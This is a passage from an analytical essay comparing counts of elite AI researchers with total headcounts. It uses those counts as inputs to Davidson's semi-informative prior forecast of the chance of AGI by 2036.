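The weights *w* compare researchers with each other, so even perfect weights leave out *A* if it affects everyone equally. If the weighted number of people grows by 29% in a year while *A* rises by 50%, effort grows by 94% (1.29 × 1.5 = 1.94). A count of people could stand for total effort when AI contributed little and *A* was close to 1, but this is no longer true at Anthropic.

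*A* is also unlikely to be the same everywhere. Companies can use their own models before releasing them and can afford to run thousands of copies, while a doctoral student may have only a public model and a small budget. A count of people therefore understates effort most at the companies whose researchers it is already most likely to miss.

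## Comparing the elite count with total headcount

Whether the elite has grown faster or slower than the field depends on which headcount an analyst uses. The number of authors grew by about 7% a year in one database of computer science papers and by about 23% a year in another over the same period. One source implies growth of 34% a year for AI alone. An elite that grew by 28% a year would have grown faster than either computer science count but slower than the AI count.

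### What the headcount sources count

The closest thing to a census comes from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) counted everyone with a computer science paper there. The count rose from 155,620 people in 2021 to 308,583 in 2025, or 19% a year. For eight AI-related categories, the paper's figures imply growth of 34% a year between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, compared with 8% in mathematics and 6% in physics.

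Part of that growth comes from more researchers posting preprints. In DBLP, an index of computer science papers published in journals or at conferences, the number of authors grew by only 7% a year between 2010–2012 and 2021–2023, while the number on arXiv grew by 23% a year. Over roughly the same years, the share of DBLP authors who also had a preprint on arXiv rose by 25 percentage points. If it rose from 5% to 30%, for example, that change alone would add about 15% a year to arXiv's author count, nearly enough to explain the gap. About three quarters of the people who posted their first computer science preprint between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. Some of them came from other fields, but the largest group already worked in computer science.

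Publication databases count papers, and their totals depend on what qualifies as AI. Stanford HAI found about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, which is growth of 9% a year. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025), an announcement from the research technology company Digital Science, gives only 60,000 for 2024. ETO, an observatory of emerging technology at Georgetown University, counts an average of 77,000 AI articles a year from China alone between 2019 and 2024. The growth rates differ much less than the totals, since Digital Science's figures imply about 8% a year since 2000. But joining Digital Science's early figures to Stanford HAI's recent ones would create a false fourfold jump. Even Stanford HAI's own reports may not be comparable with each other, because it has used its current database only since 2025.

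Digital Science also reports 30,000 "active" AI researchers in China. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, that is more than in the US, Britain and the rest of Europe combined, so China and those places together have fewer than 60,000. That is few for a field that publishes 60,000 papers a year, most with several authors. Digital Science probably counts only people who publish regularly, but its announcement doesn't define "active".

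Other sources count jobs, or a mixture of jobs and research. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (June 2026) estimates that 519,000 people in the United States design, train or deploy AI systems. CSET, a Georgetown research centre, trained a classifier to recognise such jobs and used a dataset of employee profiles to estimate how many people hold them. It says earlier counts were larger because they also included people who only use AI tools at work or whose jobs AI may change. interface's *talent in talent out* covers 1.6 million technical AI professionals worldwide, excluding China's domestic workforce. LinkedIn-style profiles are also less reliable for tracking change over time, because a programmer can become an AI specialist in the data by changing a job title.

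Stanford HAI also publishes figures from the data company Zeki, which identifies people outside China by their papers, datasets and models. The figures add up to about 523,000 "top" AI authors and inventors in 21 countries in 2025. This is a broad use of "top", since the American total alone is more than eight times the number of people with a paper at NeurIPS that year.

Conference attendance figures are easy to find but even further from a headcount. Stanford HAI's total for the large AI conferences was about 101,000 in 2025, and someone who went to three of them counts three times. At NeurIPS, attendance doubled between 2019 and 2025 while the estimated number of main-track authors more than quadrupled. There were 38 authors for every 100 attendees in 2019 and 88 in 2025, so attendance is now a poor measure of how many people do the research.

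| Source | Who or what counts | Latest figure | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Niu and colleagues, arXiv | Authors of a computer science preprint that year | 308,583 (2025) | 19% (2021–2025) |
| Li, Niu and colleagues, arXiv AI categories | Authors of an AI preprint that year | No annual figure | 34% (2010–12 to 2023–25) |
| Li, Niu and colleagues, DBLP | Authors of a formal computer science publication | No annual figure | 7% (2010–12 to 2021–23) |
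| Stanford HAI, publications | English-language AI publications | 258,000 (2024) | 9% (2013–2024) |
| Digital Science | "Active" AI researchers in China | 30,000 (2025 report) | None for people |
| Stanford HAI, from Zeki | Authors and inventors in 21 countries, without China | 523,000 (2025) | None for the total |
| CSET | US workers who develop AI systems | 519,000 (March 2026) | None |
| interface | Technical AI professionals, without China's domestic workforce | 1.6 million | None |
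| NeurIPS attendance | Registrations, in person and online | 26,382 (2025) | 12.5% (2019–2025) |

### Putting both counts on the same footing

An elite count and a headcount can be compared fairly only if they cover the same years, define AI in the same way and use the same rule for who is active. Otherwise, even the size of the elite is a guess. The Carnegie Endowment's figures imply that about 10,500 authors at NeurIPS 2025 worked in China, which is 35% of Digital Science's headcount of 30,000. The other 15,000 or so, who worked elsewhere, are only 3% of Zeki's headcount of 523,000. MacroPolo's top-20% label falls between these percentages, but neither confirms it.

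The elite count and the headcount need the same rule for who is active, because many researchers don't post papers every year. More than half of the 2021 arXiv authors posted no computer science paper there in 2025. Another 36,574 people had posted before 2021, skipped that year and posted again in 2025. Many of them were presumably still doing research in 2021. If the elite included everyone with a main-track paper in the last five years but the headcount included only this year's authors, the elite's share of the total would be overstated.

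Once the two series match, the elite's share of the field changes each year by

(1 + elite growth) ÷ (1 + headcount growth) − 1

For example, if the elite grows by 28% in a year and headcount by 25%, the elite's share of headcount rises by 2.4%, such as from 10% to 10.24%.

The longest period the main series share is 2021 to 2025, because Li, Niu and colleagues report arXiv author counts only for 2021 and 2025. Asterisks in the table mark estimates.

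| | 2019 | 2021 | 2025 | Growth a year, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Headcount** | | | | |
| Computer science authors on arXiv | gap | 155,620 | 308,583 | 19% |
| AI authors on arXiv | gap | 101,000* | 247,000* | 25%* |
| **Elite** | | | | |
| NeurIPS main-track authors | 5,000* | 8,800* | 23,300* | 28%* |
| NeurIPS oral authors | 150* | 270* | 530* | 18%* |
| arXiv authors with credit for more than four papers | gap | 800* | 2,512 | 33%* |
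| AI 2000 list of cited researchers | gap | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0%, by rule |
| Researchers above a fixed citation standard | gap | gap | gap | unknown |

The AI row is the weakest because it relies on assumed annual shares. Of everyone who posted a computer science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2025, 72% posted at least one in an AI category. The row assumes that the annual share rose from 65% in 2021 to 80% in 2025. The NeurIPS figures for 2019 and 2021 are estimated from paper counts, assuming that the number of people per paper changed steadily between the years with better estimates.

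Researchers with credit for more than four papers form an elite defined by a fixed level of output. Credit is split among co-authors, so a member might have written five papers alone or been one of five authors on each of 21 papers. The 2021 figure is based on the group's total output that year and assumes that members averaged 6.9 papers each, as in 2025.

On these figures, NeurIPS main-track authors rose from about 8.7% of AI authors to 9.4%, a difference too small to trust. If the 2021 estimate of 8,800 is off by up to a tenth, the number of main-track authors grew by 25% to 31% a year. AI headcount grew by 21% a year if the AI share of arXiv authors rose from 70% to 75%, and by 27% if it rose from 60% to 80%. The elite could therefore have grown anywhere from two percentage points a year slower than the field to ten points faster.

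### Where the differences come from

The ratio of accepted authors to headcount is the product of two other ratios:

accepted authors ÷ headcount = (people who submit ÷ headcount) × (accepted authors ÷ people who submit)

A conference can outgrow the field because a larger share of researchers submit to it, because a larger share of those who submit succeed, or both. Li, Niu and colleagues found that the number of people who submitted to ICLR rose 25-fold between 2017 and 2025, or 50% a year. At its long-run growth rate of 34% a year, the number of AI authors on arXiv would have risen only about 11-fold. Most of ICLR's extra growth therefore came from a larger share of researchers submitting. That doesn't mean more researchers had become excellent, since they were choosing a young conference that had become prestigious.

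The success rate can also rise because people submit more papers each, without any change in the researchers. Between 2017 and 2025, the average number of papers per submitter at ICLR rose 37%, partly because teams grew by 44%. If the same rise happened at NeurIPS, starting from an estimated 1.7 papers per person in 2019, the share of people with at least one acceptance would go from 32% to 39% at that year's acceptance rate of 21.6%. Over eight years, the number of accepted authors would then grow 2.6% a year faster than the number of submitters. That alone would be enough to explain the small rise in NeurIPS authors as a share of AI authors.

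The number of main-track authors is also a poor way to detect falling quality, because the cut-off is a roughly fixed share of submissions. If newcomers were much weaker than existing researchers and referees still accepted about a quarter of papers, the standard would fall and the count would grow just as fast.

Oral authors differ from the rest because the programme has limited room for talks. The number of oral papers grew by 9% a year from 2021 to 2025, about half the growth rate of headcount, which happens to match Price's square-root law. Because teams got bigger, the number of oral authors grew by 18% a year, almost the same rate as all computer science authors.

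A series based on a fixed number of citations would probably show the elite growing faster than the field, because the typical number of citations can drift upwards. Missing company researchers have the opposite effect. In Stanford HAI's annual lists of the 100 most cited AI publications, the number from companies fell from 17 in 2021 and 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Companies still produce nearly all notable AI models, so it is unlikely that their best researchers had become that much less important. (Citations to recent papers are still accumulating, so the 2024 list could change.)

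The remaining explanation is a real change in the mix of researchers, and output per person gives some evidence on this. People who started posting on arXiv after 2021 were credited with an average of 0.33 papers each in 2025. In this respect they look much like the people they replaced, who posted in 2021 but not in 2025 and averaged 0.34 papers in 2021. People who posted in both years averaged 0.99 papers in 2025, but they were already above average in 2021, with 0.70 each.

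Average output across all authors fell by only 1%, so a total that weights people by their papers grew at nearly the same rate as headcount. But output became more unequal. The number of people with credit for more than four papers roughly tripled, and about nine in ten of them had already been active in 2021. The group grew mainly because established researchers wrote more, while prolific recruits contributed very little. More papers from the same person could reflect better tools, bigger laboratories or less substantial papers, but they don't add researcher-years.

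### Did top venues outgrow the field?

The number of papers at leading AI conferences appears to have grown faster than AI publications as a whole. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. That is growth of 26% a year, or slightly less if IJCAI, which didn't meet in 2014, is excluded. Stanford HAI's count of all AI publications grew by only 9% a year over nearly the same period.

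The leading conferences grew quickly while conferences' overall share of AI papers fell, which suggests that authors were increasingly concentrating on the most prestigious conferences. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) traced 496,577 papers from 41 AI conferences and 139 journals. Between 1990 and 2021, the number of journal papers rose 18-fold and the number of conference papers rose eightfold. Stanford HAI likewise found that conferences' share of AI publications fell from 37% in 2013 to 24% in 2024, though some recent conference papers may still be listed as preprints.

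The opposite argument, that the elite has grown more slowly than the field, uses a different headcount. Among AI papers on arXiv, the number of authors per paper grew slightly faster than the number of papers per author. If the same was true at the five conferences, the number of people with a paper at one of them grew by about 27% a year, compared with 34% for AI authors on arXiv. A forecaster could take this as evidence that many of the people who joined the field never publish at a top venue.

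The spread of preprints and the growth of teams both weaken that argument, because they make the number of arXiv authors grow faster than the number of researchers. In 2025, 57% of people posting their first computer science paper on arXiv had credit for less than a quarter of a paper that year, up from 47% in 2021. Most people with so little credit shared a single paper with at least four others. Someone who helps briefly with one large project adds as much to the headcount as someone who works on AI all year.

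But the case for faster elite growth has a similar flaw, because a broad count of AI publications includes much work that applies standard methods to medicine or engineering. Many of those authors were never likely to submit to NeurIPS. If the headcount is meant to count people trying to advance AI itself, 9% is probably too low and 34% too high. The top venues' 26% or 27% lies between them, and we can't tell from present data whether it is above or below the true figure.

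### A test for a real change

A difference between elite growth and headcount growth is more likely to be real if it persists when the analyst repeats the comparison with another conference, then with a stricter or looser definition of the elite, then with papers or first authors instead of all authors. The size of the gap will vary, but if its direction also changes, the gap is probably an artifact of the method.

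The next table starts this test with papers, which need no matching of names.

| Papers | Growth a year, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| All computer science on arXiv | 18% |
| NeurIPS main track | 23% |
| ICML | 30% |
| ICLR | 44% |
| NeurIPS orals and spotlights | 25% |
| NeurIPS orals only | 9% |

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR all grew faster than computer science preprints, and at NeurIPS this is true of both people and papers. It isn't true if only orals are counted, but organizers choose the number of orals when they schedule the conference. It is less certain that the three conferences outgrew AI research. ICML and ICLR probably did, but the NeurIPS lead is within the uncertainty about AI headcount. Even where the lead is real, the ICLR submission figures suggest that it mostly reflects where people send their papers.

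The slow growth of orals depends on what is counted. Adding spotlights raises the growth rate from 9% to 25%, mostly because spotlights jumped in 2025, and counting people instead of papers raises it to 18%.

The growing group of very prolific authors passes one part of the test. Li, Niu and colleagues found that people with more than four papers also raised average output when only the first author of each paper got credit. No other venue has a comparable series, and the only published cut-off is four papers. The typical strong researcher's output does not seem to have changed much. Among people who had been in the top 5% by first-author papers in 2018–2020 and were still publishing as first authors, average output rose by about a third between 2021 and 2025, but the median stayed at two papers a year.

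Current data can't confirm or rule out the two explanations that matter most to a forecaster, a change in the number of highly cited researchers and a change in average quality. No data series counts highly cited researchers using a constant citation window and a constant standard. Acceptance rates hide changes in average quality, and unpublished company research distorts estimates of it.

An analyst could get some evidence on whether newcomers are getting weaker by comparing them with established researchers in the same year, when both groups face the same referees and citation habits. Newcomers will usually do worse because they have had less time to learn. If each year's intake is weaker than the last, the gap should widen over time, whether it is measured by main-track acceptance, orals or citations. The analyst could start with ICLR's public submissions, but the result would also have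 to hold at NeurIPS or ICML, because a widening gap at ICLR alone could mean that ICLR had begun to attract a different kind of beginner.

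## Using the count in a forecast of AGI

In a 2021 report, Davidson asks what someone could reasonably believe about AGI after going into isolation in 1956, the year researchers founded the field of AI at Dartmouth College. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into AI and that no one has built AGI yet.

The simplest answer uses a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Each year counts as a trial that either produces AGI or fails. After *n* failures and no successes, the rule puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2), as if one "virtual success" and one "virtual failure" had occurred before the real trials began. As of 2020, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it implies that in 1956 people should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within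 ten years, which is far too optimistic for such an ambitious project.

Davidson keeps one virtual success but raises the number of virtual failures to 299, so the chance of success on the first attempt (the first-trial probability) is 1/300. This implies a 25% chance of AGI within 100 years of starting.

The figure of 1/300 is a judgement based on loose comparisons. Davidson lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved, with a median time of 75 years. Notable mathematical conjectures have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. Technologies that transform work and society are rare, which suggests a first-trial probability below 1/130. Davidson considers all these arguments fairly weak and accepts anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100. (Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the report, gives the first-trial probability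 as 4%. That is actually the chance of AGI by 2036 if the first-trial probability is 1/300 and each year is one trial.)

### Why a trial is a percentage rise

Counting years leaves out how many people are working, so Davidson also tries a version in which each 1% rise in total researcher-years is one trial, with a constant but unknown chance of success.

The reason for using percentages comes from a standard economic model of research. If *T* is the level of AI technology and *N* is the number of researchers, the model says that technology improves at the rate

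d*T*/d*t* = *δN* *T*^φ

Here *δ* is a constant, and φ measures how past progress affects new research. Progress makes further research easier if φ is positive and harder if it is negative. Data on many fields suggest that φ is below 1, because the number of researchers has grown exponentially while technology has improved at a roughly steady percentage rate. If *R* is the total number of researcher-years so far, solving the equation gives

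*T* ∝ *R*^(1/(1 − φ))

A 1% rise in *R* therefore always raises *T* by the same percentage. With φ at 0.5, for example, it raises *T* by 2.01%. Davidson also assumes that each 1% improvement in technology has the same chance of producing AGI, so each 1% rise in researcher-years does too.

Davidson rejects the alternative of counting every researcher-year as one trial, because exponential growth would then concentrate nearly all the probability in a short period. The forecast probability of AGI in the next year would also be just as high after a thousand years of failure.

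Davidson sets the first-trial probability for the new trials by assuming that the original 1/300 was right for a field growing at a typical rate. The report uses 4.3% a year, the long-run growth rate of American research effort, as the typical rate. If AI research had grown at 4.3%, counting researcher-years would give the same forecast as counting calendar years. Faster growth means more trials each year and usually a higher chance of AGI.

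The growth rates available to Davidson ranged from 3% to 21% a year and came from different kinds of data. Attendance at the largest conferences rose by 21% a year between 2011 and 2018. According to the OECD, AI publications had grown by 9% a year since 1980 but only 3% a year in the latest decade. Davidson chose 11.4% a year, the 2019 AI Index's figure for peer-reviewed papers.

### A formula for steady growth

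With one virtual success, the forecast reduces to a short formula. Let *B* be the number of virtual failures, so that

*B* = 1/(first-trial probability) − 1

After *m* real failures, the chance that the next trial also fails is (*B* + *m*)/(*B* + *m* + 1). The chance that the next *M* trials all fail is the product of *M* such fractions. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving (*B* + *m*)/(*B* + *m* + *M*). The chance of at least one success is therefore

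*P* = *M*/(*B* + *m* + *M*)

It is easiest to define a trial as a 4.3% rise in total researcher-years, so that a typical field has one trial a year. (Davidson's 1% trials are about four times as numerous and each is about a quarter as likely to succeed, so the answer is almost identical.) If total researcher-years grow at a steady rate *g*, the number of trials each year is

*k* = ln(1 + *g*)/ln(1.043)

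After *n* years of failure there have been *kn* trials, and the next *D* years will bring *kD* more. The formula becomes

*P* = *kD*/(*B* + *kn* + *kD*)

For a forecast made at the end of 2020 for 2036, *n* is 64 and *D* is 16. With *B* at 299, the formula closely matches Davidson's results.

| Growth a year | Trials a year (*k*) | Formula | Davidson's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.70 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
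| 7% | 1.61 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 11% | 2.48 | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| 16% | 3.53 | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 21% | 4.53 | 11.0% | 11% |

Growth is seven times as fast in the last row as in the first, but the probability is only about 3.5 times as high. Faster growth adds future trials, which raise the probability, but it also means that more trials have already failed, which lowers it. The formula can't give more than *D*/(*n* + *D*), which is 16/80, or 20%, however fast the growth. Laplace's rule also gives 20%.

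### Conference growth in the formula

From 2018 to 2025, the number of orals at NeurIPS grew by 14.4% a year and the number of accepted papers by 26.6%. The next table uses both as possible growth rates for research effort, alongside Davidson's preferred figure. For a forecast made at the end of 2026, *n* is 70 and *D* is 10.

| Series | Growth a year | AGI by 2036, as of 2020 | AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2026 |
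|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 11.4% | 8.1% | 5.1% |
| NeurIPS orals | 14.4% | 9.2% | 5.8% |
| NeurIPS accepted papers | 26.6% | 12.0% | 7.5% |

The later forecasts are lower because six more years have passed without AGI and there are six fewer years in which it could arrive.

Replacing accepted papers with orals lowers the latest forecast by less than two percentage points. Most of that gap comes from counting papers instead of people. By the earlier estimates, the number of oral authors grew by about 25% a year and the number of main-track authors by about 28%, which give forecasts of 7.3% and 7.6%.

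All these figures are calculated as if growth measured over about seven years had held for the seventy years since 1956. This is clearly wrong for accepted papers, because 26.6% annual growth since 1956 would lead to the 5,290 papers of 2025 only if the field had started with less than a thousandth of a paper a year.

A rough long-run growth rate can be calculated from just a first and a last headcount. Davidson assumes there were ten researchers in 1956. One count of 22,400 people who published AI research in 2019 implies growth of 13% a year. An estimate of 200,000 AI researchers, from a 2017 source, implies about 17%, and the estimate of 247,000 AI authors on arXiv in 2025 implies 16%. The headcounts differ by a factor of 11, but over so many years this changes the growth rate by only about four points, and the forecast as of the end of 2026 stays between 5.5% and 6.2%. Davidson's figure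 of ten is a guess, but starting with 30 would lower each growth rate by only about two points.

### When growth changes

A long-run average doesn't solve the problem if growth has recently sped up, because the formula assumes one rate for both past and future. In that case, an analyst has to add up the researcher-years and calculate the number of trials between two dates directly:

trials = ln(*R* at the end/*R* at the start)/ln(1.043)

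Suppose research effort grew by 11.4% a year until 2018 and by 26.6% a year since then. By the end of 2026 there have been about 190 failed trials, compared with 392 if growth had always been 26.6%. The next ten years have only slightly fewer trials, 53 instead of 56, because accumulated effort takes time to catch up with the faster growth in annual effort. The chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 7.5% to 9.8%.

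In a footnote to the copy on Open Philanthropy's old website, Davidson similarly compares 16% growth throughout with 11% growth until 2020 and 16% afterwards. The choice made little difference to that forecast, and could raise or lower it depending on the first-trial probability. The choice matters more with conference data because 26.6% growth is much higher than any plausible average since 1956.

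The formula fails if the number of top researchers never grows, as with a fixed-number cut-off. It then gives *k* = 0 and no chance of AGI, even though the same number of people do research every year. If their number had been constant since 1956, total effort would rise from 64 years' worth in 2020 to 80 in 2036. The natural logarithm of 80/64 is 0.22, equivalent to about five trials, compared with 0.67, or 16 trials, at 4.3% growth. With a constant number of researchers, the chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2020, would be about 1.3%, assuming that the field began with one to ten years' worth of earlier effort.

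Some such assumption is unavoidable because, if *R* started at zero, the first researcher-year would be an infinite percentage rise and so contain infinitely many trials. More generally, the logarithm gives the small amount of work done in the field's founding decades as much influence as the far larger amount done recently.

Future growth is uncertain too. If growth continued at 26.6% a year, NeurIPS would accept about 71,000 papers in 2036. Davidson points out that exponential growth in the number of researchers must eventually end, since even at 12.9% a year, 22,000 researchers would become 360 million by 2100. If annual effort stopped growing after 2026, the 9.8% forecast would fall to 4.8%. Ten more years at the 2026 level would still nearly triple total effort, because so much of the work is recent.

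### What the elite series has to get right

The size of the elite doesn't matter if its share of the field is constant. If 20% of researchers have always been elite, the numerator and denominator of the ratio in the trial formula are both 20% of their values for the whole field, so the ratio is the same, as it would be with 1%. An analyst therefore doesn't need to know whether NeurIPS authors are the top 20%, only whether that percentage has changed.

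The series also has to go back to 1956 or join plausibly to one that does. ICML, the oldest of the three conferences, dates from 1980, so there are no authors to count for the first 24 years. Early NeurIPS programmes were nearly fixed in size, which makes them a poor guide to growth in the 1990s. An analyst can use publication or membership records for the earlier decades, but must match the two series in years when they overlap. If one covers everyone and the other only an elite, joining them without rescaling creates a sudden artificial change in the forecast's input.

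Any adjustment for quality must also apply to the 4.3% comparison rate. Ekerdt and Wu estimated that average ability in American research generally falls by 1.2% a year, and we could assume the same decline in AI.

| Adjustment for falling ability | AI growth | Comparison growth | AGI by 2036, as of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 4.3% | 8.1% |
| AI only | 10.1% | 4.3% | 7.6% |
| Both | 10.1% | 3.0% | 9.2% |

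Adjusting only the AI series moves the forecast in the wrong direction, lowering it when adjusting both series would raise it above its original level. The same fall in ability removes a larger share of a slow growth rate than of a fast one, so adjusting both makes AI's growth look even more unusual by comparison.

The comparison rate is also uncertain because fields grow at very different speeds. Davidson tries 8.6% as well, which is near the top of the range for individual fields. With AI growth at 11%, this lowers the forecast from 7.9% to 5.1%. (The appendix table with these results is mislabelled as using 4.3%.) For a forecast made at the end of 2026, the higher comparison rate lowers the steady-growth result from 5.8% to 3.8% for orals and from 7.5% to 5.4% for accepted papers. The choice of comparison rate therefore changes the result about as much as the choice between the two conference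 series.

### Which error matters more?

The next table compares uncertainty about the elite with uncertainty about the first-trial probability. It shows the chance of AGI by 2036 as of the end of 2026, assuming effort grew 11.4% a year until 2018 and at the rate in the first column from then on.

| Growth since 2018 | First-trial probability 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (fixed number of researchers) | 0.9% | 2.2% | 3.7% |
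| 11.4% (no change) | 2.1% | 5.1% | 8.4% |
| 14.4% (orals) | 2.5% | 6.0% | 9.9% |
| 26.6% (accepted papers) | 4.3% | 9.8% | 15.5% |

Counting accepted papers instead of orals multiplies the forecast by about 1.6, while moving from the lowest to the highest first-trial probability multiplies it by about four. A forecaster with limited time would therefore gain more from better evidence on how often ambitious research projects succeed than from a more careful count of NeurIPS talks.

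The first row is the exception, because it assumes that the number of people who matter stopped growing in 2018. Its forecast is less than a quarter of the one based on accepted papers. That difference is as large as the one from changing the first-trial probability. Conference data cannot rule out this assumption, because it depends on whether discovery needs a fixed number of leading researchers or benefits from everyone above some standard. The choice of cut-off can therefore matter much more than errors in the count.

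Other settings change the forecast about as much as the choice between orals and papers. Using half a virtual success instead of one makes each failure count for more and lowers Davidson's central result for researcher-years from 7.9% to 5.8%. Starting the count in 2000, about when computers as powerful as the brain first became affordable, removes most of the failures and raises the central result to about 10%. With a high first-trial probability, the late start raises the result from 15% to 25%.

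Davidson's overall forecast depends even less on the count. He gives researcher-years a starting weight of 30% and divides the rest among calendar years, computing power and the possibility that AGI is impossible. At that weight, counting accepted papers instead of orals, which raises the researcher-year forecast from 6.0% to 9.8%, would raise the overall forecast by only about one percentage point.

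### Does a first trial mean anything?

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objects that AI research had no clear first trial and that giving one a probability makes no sense. The commenter argues that early attempts at an invention have essentially no chance of success, and that success becomes likely only once the necessary knowledge and materials exist. Thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light bulb, but by the late 19th century there were dozens of working designs.

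Another commenter replies that Thomas Edison found a good filament by testing thousands of materials, each much like a lottery ticket. The objector answers that Edison's search was only a short part of the history of electric lighting. That seems right, so the example supports a constant chance of success over a few years but not over seventy.

Davidson accepts that the assumption is unrealistic but argues that it has little effect on the result. The length of a trial is arbitrary, and changing it from a year to a month makes no real difference if the forecaster keeps the same chance of success over a longer period. The 1/300 is therefore best read as a 25% chance of AGI within a century of starting, which has a clear meaning whether or not "the first trial" does.

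Davidson also tests models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. The chance of AGI then starts near zero and rises for some decades, as the objector says it should. The table shows the results when every model gives a 25% chance of AGI in the first century and each calendar year is a trial.

| Separate achievements needed | AGI by 2036, as of 2020 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% |
| 2 | 5.4% |
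| 100 | 6.9% |

The more complicated models give somewhat higher forecasts because they move probability from the early years to later ones. They also don't specify how many achievements remain, so there could be only one. If we knew that several independent ones remained, the forecast could be much lower. With Laplace's original 50% first-trial probability for each, requiring three achievements instead of one would reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 0.8%.

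Finally, Davidson replies that the framework doesn't need trials. A forecaster can instead start with a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will require. With one virtual success, the probability that the *n*th unit of effort is the one that succeeds is about *B*/(*B* + *n*)², which drops to about a quarter of its starting value when *n* reaches *B*. Davidson expects other reasonable distributions to change the forecast by less than a factor of two, but says that the argument isn't conclusive.

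These replies answer the complaint that the model is meaningless, but the 25% is still subjective. The shape of the distribution could also make a factor-of-two difference, which is larger than the gap between orals and accepted papers.

### Leaving out observed progress

Davidson deliberately left what AI systems can do out of the prior. In 2021 he thought this made its near-term forecasts too high, because the systems of the time were far from AGI. Assuming that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2025 lowered the overall probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

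Evidence about AI systems can now shift a forecast in the opposite direction. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

The steady-growth formula gives a probability of AGI in the year to the end of 2027 of 0.6% using the growth rate of orals, and 0.8% using that of accepted papers. A better count of researchers couldn't bring these figures close to the AI Futures Project's forecast, because even with infinitely fast growth the formula gives at most 1/71, or 1.4%, for the 71st year of research. Anyone who finds the AI Futures Project's evidence convincing should therefore give the formula's prior very little weight.
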